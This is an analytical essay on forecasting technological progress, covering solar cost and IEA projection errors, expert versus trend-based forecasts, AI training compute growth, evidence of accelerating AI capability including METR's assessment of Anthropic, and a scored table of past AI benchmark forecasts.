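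To test this, Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting. For each past year, they forecast later costs from the previous six years of data and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks in successive years tend to have the same sign. Farmer and Lafond then let a share θ of each shock recur in the following year, and with θ = 0.63 the model matched the errors. However, they chose that value to fit the errors, and direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

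For solar modules, with 33 years of past changes and K = 0.15, the model gives these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Median cost, today = 100 | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, θ = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 61 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 37 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

About two thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error of the median. Repeated errors are one sign of slow updating, but here a forecaster could gain little by reacting to them. When Farmer and Lafond used the repetition to adjust their forecasts, accuracy improved by only a few per cent.

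Their results also suggest updating an estimate of the drift slowly. Forecasts became more accurate as they averaged over more years, up to 16 years, the longest window reported in detail. The average age of the data in a 16-year window is about the same as in an adaptive rule with a gain of about 0.12 a year, which is almost the same as the gain in the productivity study. Trends broke in some of the series, but not often enough to make quick updating worthwhile on average.

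Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, so a change in a faster trend is not much easier to detect. In Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, K is about 0.10 for a technology that improves by 0.1 a year in logarithms and 0.40 for one that improves by 0.5. Suppose the rate of improvement doubles, and a forecaster had given this a 5% chance. By the earlier formula for detecting a break, she would need about five years of annual data for the slower technology and four for the faster one before she considered the break more likely than not.

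### Two ways to underestimate solar power

A forecaster can underestimate progress by failing to extend a steady exponential trend, or by extending it without noticing that it has steepened. We can roughly separate these two errors using solar costs in the 2010s.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made them with integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and climate and inform the UN's climate panel. For comparison, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* extended a trend using data only up to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, a fall of about 10% a year.

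| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, 2010 = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projection | under 6% | over 54 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35 |
| Outcome | 15% | 20 |

If costs had fallen at the average projected rate, the cost in 2020 would have been 3.9 times the actual cost. Ignoring the trend accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the faster fall after 2010 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The split is approximate because the trend comes from a different cost series than the projections.

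It isn't clear that the downward trend in solar costs steepened. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives some evidence that it did, reporting that each doubling of production cut the cost of silicon modules by 32% between 2006 and 2020, compared with 25% over 40 years. But expensive materials had pushed solar costs up in the years before 2010, so part of the later fall was a return to the old trend. In Farmer and Lafond's model, if costs fell by 15% a year for a decade instead of the expected 10%, the result would be less than one standard deviation from the forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe the costs of both modules and the rest of the system as falling roughly exponentially since 1990, by 12% a year.

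Even if the annual decline in solar costs did accelerate from 10% to 15%, forecasters could not reasonably have recognised the change quickly from costs alone. Because shocks to solar costs are so large, a forecaster who initially gave such a break a 5% probability would need about 40 years of annual data to raise that probability to 50%. Missing the change was therefore excusable, but projecting a decline of 2.6% a year when costs had been falling by 10% was much less excusable.

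Many of the modellers used Wright's law but added limits on how fast people could install solar power and a floor below which its cost could never fall, so their 2.6% didn't come from averaging past changes with too low a gain. They added the limits because these models calculate the cheapest energy system, often assuming perfect foresight, and would otherwise show solar power being built implausibly fast. Way and colleagues found no empirical support for the floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

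Recent projections are closer to the trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios from 13 models with their own forecasts of investment costs in 2040. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios were above their median forecast, compared with 38% for wind power. Most of the solar gap disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs, so the error was mainly in the level of costs, which is easier to fix than a wrong rate of decline.

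### Solar power in the IEA's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year, so its projections show how one institution responded to a long run of errors. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher in Eindhoven, plotted successive projections of annual solar installations against actual installations. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reported that the projections had been too low every year since 2002. Hannam (2026), *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, includes a similar chart from a new book.

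Projections from successive editions overlap, so their errors aren't independent, and the shape of the projections matters more than their number. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that each edition of the IEA's main scenario started from the latest figure and then held annual installations roughly constant, so the IEA fully corrected the level but never the growth rate. In Lafond and colleagues' data, solar production grew by about 37% a year. At that pace, a flat projection is too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 4.8 after five, and the next edition repeats the error from a higher starting point. The projection for any given year also rises by about 37% with each edition, so anyone who had followed a few editions could have predicted the next revision.

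This is a failure to extrapolate, and it would have produced the same errors even if solar growth had never sped up. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant departure from exponential growth in solar capacity.

The errors became very large. One edition's scenario had the world adding only 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity a year through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) counted 456 GW of new solar capacity in 2023 and 602 GW in 2024. New solar capacity in 2024 therefore exceeded the scenario's annual figure for all renewables by 458 GW.

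The IEA's newest projections still show flat annual solar additions. The two scenarios in its 2025 outlook average 540 and 650 GW of new capacity a year (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). In November 2026 it forecast 3.6 terawatts for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over the six years, almost exactly the amount added in 2024.

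A flat forecast may be right this time. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its solar forecast (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* attributes a cut of more than 129 GW in the renewables forecast for China to a new government policy on auctions. Renewable additions then dipped in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026*. So the IEA responded quickly and in the right direction to a visible policy change, although for years it had not responded to its own errors.

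### Whether scenarios count as forecasts

The usual reply to such criticism is that these numbers are not forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* describes the outlook as a range of scenarios for possible futures, and Way and colleagues note that modellers say "projections" for the same reason. A scenario that holds today's policies fixed can be too low if governments then adopt stronger ones, even if nobody reasoned badly.

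But in that case, scenarios that assume strong policies should have been accurate or too optimistic, and they were too pessimistic as well. Way and colleagues looked separately at the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technological progress, and the projected costs were still consistently far above actual costs. The IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions has solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, according to a pv magazine article. Actual installations came within 10% of that peak in 2024.

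The IEA also publishes five-year figures that it does call forecasts. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* argues that these were also far below actual installations. Commercial forecasters, who sell predictions rather than policy scenarios, made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. Installations passed that level in 2020 and reached almost five times that level by 2024. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for 2021 was 124–157 GW, which it later raised to 160–209 GW.

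The reply therefore explains some of the IEA's errors but not their pattern. The commercial record suggests that part of the growth was hard for anyone to foresee. But forecasters who read the same news and each other's reports can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they were all reasoning well.

### Experts against models

Surveys that ask experts for probabilities avoid the problem of scenarios. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such surveys with forecasts made from past data using four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. It checks both against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' 5%–95% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally narrower. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts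 underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both methods produced median cost forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Because the models extend past trends, their errors suggest that progress had sped up. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. This is the best evidence in the energy record for a real acceleration, but it is weak. If each median had an even chance of being too high, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time, and more often if the technologies' costs moved together. Meng and colleagues also warn that they studied one period and a set of related technologies.

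Two comparable surveys show how experts revised their forecasts of wind power costs. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading specialists in 2015 for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). Costs then fell much faster than the specialists had predicted. When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey about five years later for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, forecasts of the cost in 2050 were about 50% lower than in the first survey.

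Part of that large revision reflected the lower starting point. The new forecasts imply that costs will fall by only 1.5–2.2% a year over about 30 years. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Experts who knew this had a good reason to forecast less progress than the past trend implies, so the low forecasts don't necessarily mean that the experts updated the level and neglected the trend, as the IEA did.

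Experts may also forecast cautiously to protect their reputations. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years. Solar costs fell by that much between 2010 and 2020.

### Technologies that did not improve

Judging forecasters by solar power alone would make caution look worse than it is, because solar power is famous partly for how much its costs fell. Farmer and Lafond cite research that found that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. In their own data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year. Way and colleagues report that the costs of carbon capture have not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant.

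The tests of Moore's law partly share this selection problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining 53, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

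A forecaster who gives a new technology only an even chance of improving should expect less progress than successful technologies achieve. Her forecast will look too cautious if the technology succeeds, as in the first section's example of a one-in-five chance of faster doubling.

By 2010, the cost history of solar power was strong evidence of a falling trend. Costs had fallen by an average of 10% a year for 30 years. If yearly shocks were of the size that Farmer and Lafond estimated, that record multiplies the odds of a falling trend over a flat one by about 1,600. If a shock in one year also tends to be followed by a similar one the next (autocorrelation parameter θ = 0.63), the factor is still about 50, which would raise the probability of a falling trend from 50% to 98%.

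A general distrust of rapid progress can't explain the nuclear forecasts, which were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention herding and vested interests as possible sources of bias in expert opinion, and either could make forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic. For both nuclear and solar power, extending the recorded trend would probably have produced more accurate forecasts than the experts made.

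## Compute growth and the speed-up in AI capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can often estimate it, so forecasters have used it as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. For example, Epoch AI estimated that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It multiplied the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) by the 14.8 trillion tokens in the training data, and then by 6, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Compute growth sped up around 2010, but capability growth didn't speed up until 2024, so the earlier change did little to help forecasters anticipate the later one.

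### Forecasts of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

Later estimates showed slower growth. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months.

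The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations in October 2017, and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for three later models:

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Forecast | Forecast too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 380 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 5,200 |
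| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 64,000 |

The training run forecast for July 2025 would have needed about 1.7 billion Nvidia H100 chips for a year, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for a model trained on them. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, and because it came at the end of the series, it made the trend look steeper. GPT-3 used only about one and a half times as much compute two and a half years later.

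Compute growth had risen from 0.6 doublings a year to about 2, but OpenAI's 2018 figure implied 3.5. Anyone who extrapolated from that figure overreacted to a real acceleration. A forecaster who moved just under half of the way from 0.6 to 3.5 would have been about right.

The largest runs have since stayed close to the slower trend. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute doubled every 5.8 months. At four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-4, the largest runs of March 2026 would have used between 1.3 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

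In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the figure covers all stages of training. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models. The disclosure shows that a developer could advance the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that the trend implied, but it doesn't show that the largest runs stopped growing.

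### How capability can outpace compute

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers combine both sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two factors add when measured in doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which is 2.6 doublings of efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds another 2.2 doublings, and effective compute grows by about 4.8 doublings, or 27-fold, a year.

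Suppose capability rises in proportion to the number of doublings of effective compute. For capability to improve twice as fast, effective compute must double 9.5 times a year. If compute still contributes 2.2 of those doublings, efficiency must contribute 7.3 instead of 2.6, which means improving 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra (2026) arrives at a similar factor of 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

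OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is one example of the efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, yet METR measured a time horizon of 42 minutes for it and 5 minutes for GPT-4. Better training methods may not account for the whole difference, because newer models often use more compute on each answer and developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Neither practice adds to the small model's training compute.

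Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can also raise capability after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

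A forecaster who watched only pretraining loss would have missed those gains, and in 2026 might have expected capability to improve faster than it did. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much.

Efficiency is also hard to measure separately from compute. Outsiders infer it from capability and estimated compute, so if they overestimate compute, they underestimate efficiency by the same factor. A constant bias would not affect the estimated growth rate. But if compute estimates went from accurate to three times too high within a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency over that year would look like a twofold one.

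Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which a method saves about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms then depends on growing compute and would shrink if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this matters little for companies' own estimates, because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute changes less over that time.

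### The slope break of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the best ECI score to date rose between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
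| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The fit uses only the 17 of the index's 149 models that set a new record. After penalising the extra parameters, Epoch AI calculated that the data favoured a break over a single line by a factor of 5.7. By Bayes's rule, that would raise a 5% probability of a break to 23%, and a 50% probability to 85%. So 20 months after the estimated break, a forecaster with only these 17 scores could still reasonably have doubted it. Real forecasters also knew that in September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

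Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons, in October 2024, but there the pace rose by only 40%. METR's own estimates depend heavily on the period, as the earlier doubling times of seven months and 131 days show. The next table uses Epoch AI's copy of METR's measurements and calculates the pace between pairs of models:

| Period | Time horizon, minutes | Months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
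| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.15 to 5.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 18.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18.7 to 289 | 4.3 |

The time horizon grew slowly for about 15 months after GPT-4, which makes the later growth look like a larger acceleration. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 5.6 months, only a little faster than before GPT-4. The measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 is also very uncertain, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. Across that interval, the last doubling time in the table ranges from 2.8 to 6.7 months.

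### Eight curves and four measures

A line with one break is only one way to describe faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants.

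| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
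| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b × exp(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, the first test fits each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measures its error on models from the following six months. Each later test adds one more model to the fit. The best curve is the one with the smallest average error. This method, called expanding-window prediction, resembles how a forecaster updates her trend after each release.

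The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models started higher than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI checked whether the ranking depended on a few results by repeating the comparison with single models or short periods left out. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only each company's main releases. The evidence for acceleration held up in these checks, but several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

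WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests companies have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The comparison is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that forecasters could have chosen the right curve in time.

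It also leaves open whether the pace rose once or is still rising. If the ECI's slope had been rising steadily by 3.6 points a year every year, the average slopes before and after April 2024 would be the same as with a single jump. The slope would then have reached 18.4 points a year at the end of 2025, and the index would gain 71 points over the next three years, compared with 46 if the slope stayed at 15.5. At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the higher forecast implies a time horizon about 32 times as long. Over one year, the two forecasts differ by only about 5 points.

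### How soon a faster pace can show

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and found that it could reliably detect the change from benchmark scores within two to three months. The method assumes that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's score then follows an S-shaped curve, close to the minimum when the benchmark is much too hard and close to 100% when it is much too easy. Overlapping benchmarks let researchers compare models that never took the same test.

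That is much faster than one would expect with the real ECI data. Record-setting models arrived about once every three months in the four years that Epoch AI studied, so a forecaster who followed only the records would typically have seen one new score in two and a half months. By the earlier formula for detecting a break, a forecaster with monthly figures who started with a 5% probability of a break could reach 50% in that time only if the noise was about two thirds the size of the break. The simulation also used one sudden break, while a real acceleration may be gradual, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

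The simulated delay is still useful as a lower limit on the time needed to recognise a doubling. A forecaster who hadn't recognised one after three months would not deserve criticism, even if all the data were public and the benchmarks worked as the method assumes, but this delay alone would not excuse missing it for two years.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a second acceleration comes from a study inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining unpublished benchmark scores, compute figures and staffing data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been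 surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind that judgement:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
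| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, so the wider range better reflects how much remains in doubt. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

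Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump no longer fits. A jump is a much less serious problem for a forecaster than a change of slope, because she can start her next forecast from the higher level.

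METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This contradicts outside analysts who suspected that Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model and would soon return to its old pace.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. Outsiders lacked this evidence, so before November 2026 they could have made worse forecasts than Anthropic's staff even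 if they reasoned just as well. Since then they have had METR's conclusion, but how far they should revise their forecasts depends on how much they trust METR's judgement.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that ran from 2024 into 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposed instead that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, perhaps because they began using reinforcement learning on a large scale at different times. The 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, a change visible in the ordinary ECI. On this account, the frontier did not double its pace twice, as it would have if both breaks had applied to the whole industry.

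This fits METR's lower figure for all developers, and METR listed an unusually slow earlier period as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller. But it does not explain why METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. If Anthropic was catching up with a method its competitor already used, its pace should level off at the new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace should keep rising unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offsets the gain.

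The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra reports that the policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. She thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

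### Disputes over the measures

A capability index has no natural unit, so its acceleration may depend on how its makers chose the scale. If each ECI point above 127, roughly the record in April 2024, counted as only 0.54 of a point, the slope after the break would be about 8.3 points a year and the acceleration would disappear. No one can prove from the scores alone that a point at 150 represents as much progress as a point at 120.

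The time horizon partly answers this objection, because METR constructed it separately and measures it in working time. Its growth also sped up, although by less. But Fithian found that not every doubling is equally hard. For many purposes, the argument about units doesn't matter. If ECI scores on the published scale come in above a forecaster's predictions every time, her predictions need correcting, whether or not the scale's points measure equal amounts of ability.

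Both measures also favour tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI points out that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically reward correct answers during training. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to grade. METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks for the same reason. The WeirdML V2 result supports this caution only weakly, because that test also consists of code that a computer can score, and its limits on attempts and tools may explain the difference just as well.

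Measurements of AI capability become noisier at the frontier because few tasks are hard enough to test the strongest models. This affects both Anthropic's benchmarks and METR's time horizon. When a model solves almost every task, a few successes or failures can change the estimate by a large factor. Under Muth's formula, forecasters should give each new score less weight when scores are noisier, so rational forecasters may respond more slowly just as progress speeds up. They can reduce this delay by adding harder tasks or looking at other evidence.

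Some evidence of a speed-up comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this would more than double a researcher's total output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. More code does not mean proportionally more research, because researchers also choose problems, run experiments and interpret results.

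Cotra worked backwards from the pace of progress to the speed-up in research labour. If AI has made efficiency improve two to three times as fast, and if research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are fairly close, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's estimate cannot confirm METR's doubling because it depends on it. The calculation does explain how employees could see an enormous change in their own work while the index rose only twice as fast as before.

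Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined rate could have risen without any company growing faster, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

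Suppose OpenAI starts with 80% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 20% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up. The industry's growth really would be accelerating, but a forecaster could have predicted this by extending each company's trend separately. Combined growth would level off at tenfold a year, and would fall if Anthropic could not sustain its pace.

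## How forecasts of AI capability compared with outcomes

Few numerical forecasts of AI capability have reached their target dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the field's main weaknesses. Most of the forecasts that can be scored come from a few surveys and from people who published their own predictions.

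In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the forecasting platform Hypermind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, the latter selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Since 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The organisation AI Digest surveyed 421 people in the winter of 2024–25 about the year ahead. The table also includes forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the writer Benjamin Todd, and two from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

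| Made | Forecasters | Target | Median or probability | Outcome | The forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aug 2021 | Hypermind | MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Jul 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU (multiple-choice exams), June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
| 2022 | XPT | Score that AI reached on MATH | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened | Too low |
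| 2022 | XPT | Score that AI reached on MMLU | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened | Too low |
| 2022 | XPT | Score that AI reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened | Too low |
| 2022 | XPT | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
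| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
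| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly too low |
| 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
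| Nov–Dec 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too low |

Most of these forecasts were too low. But many of the outcomes depended on the same few AI models, so the errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

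### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

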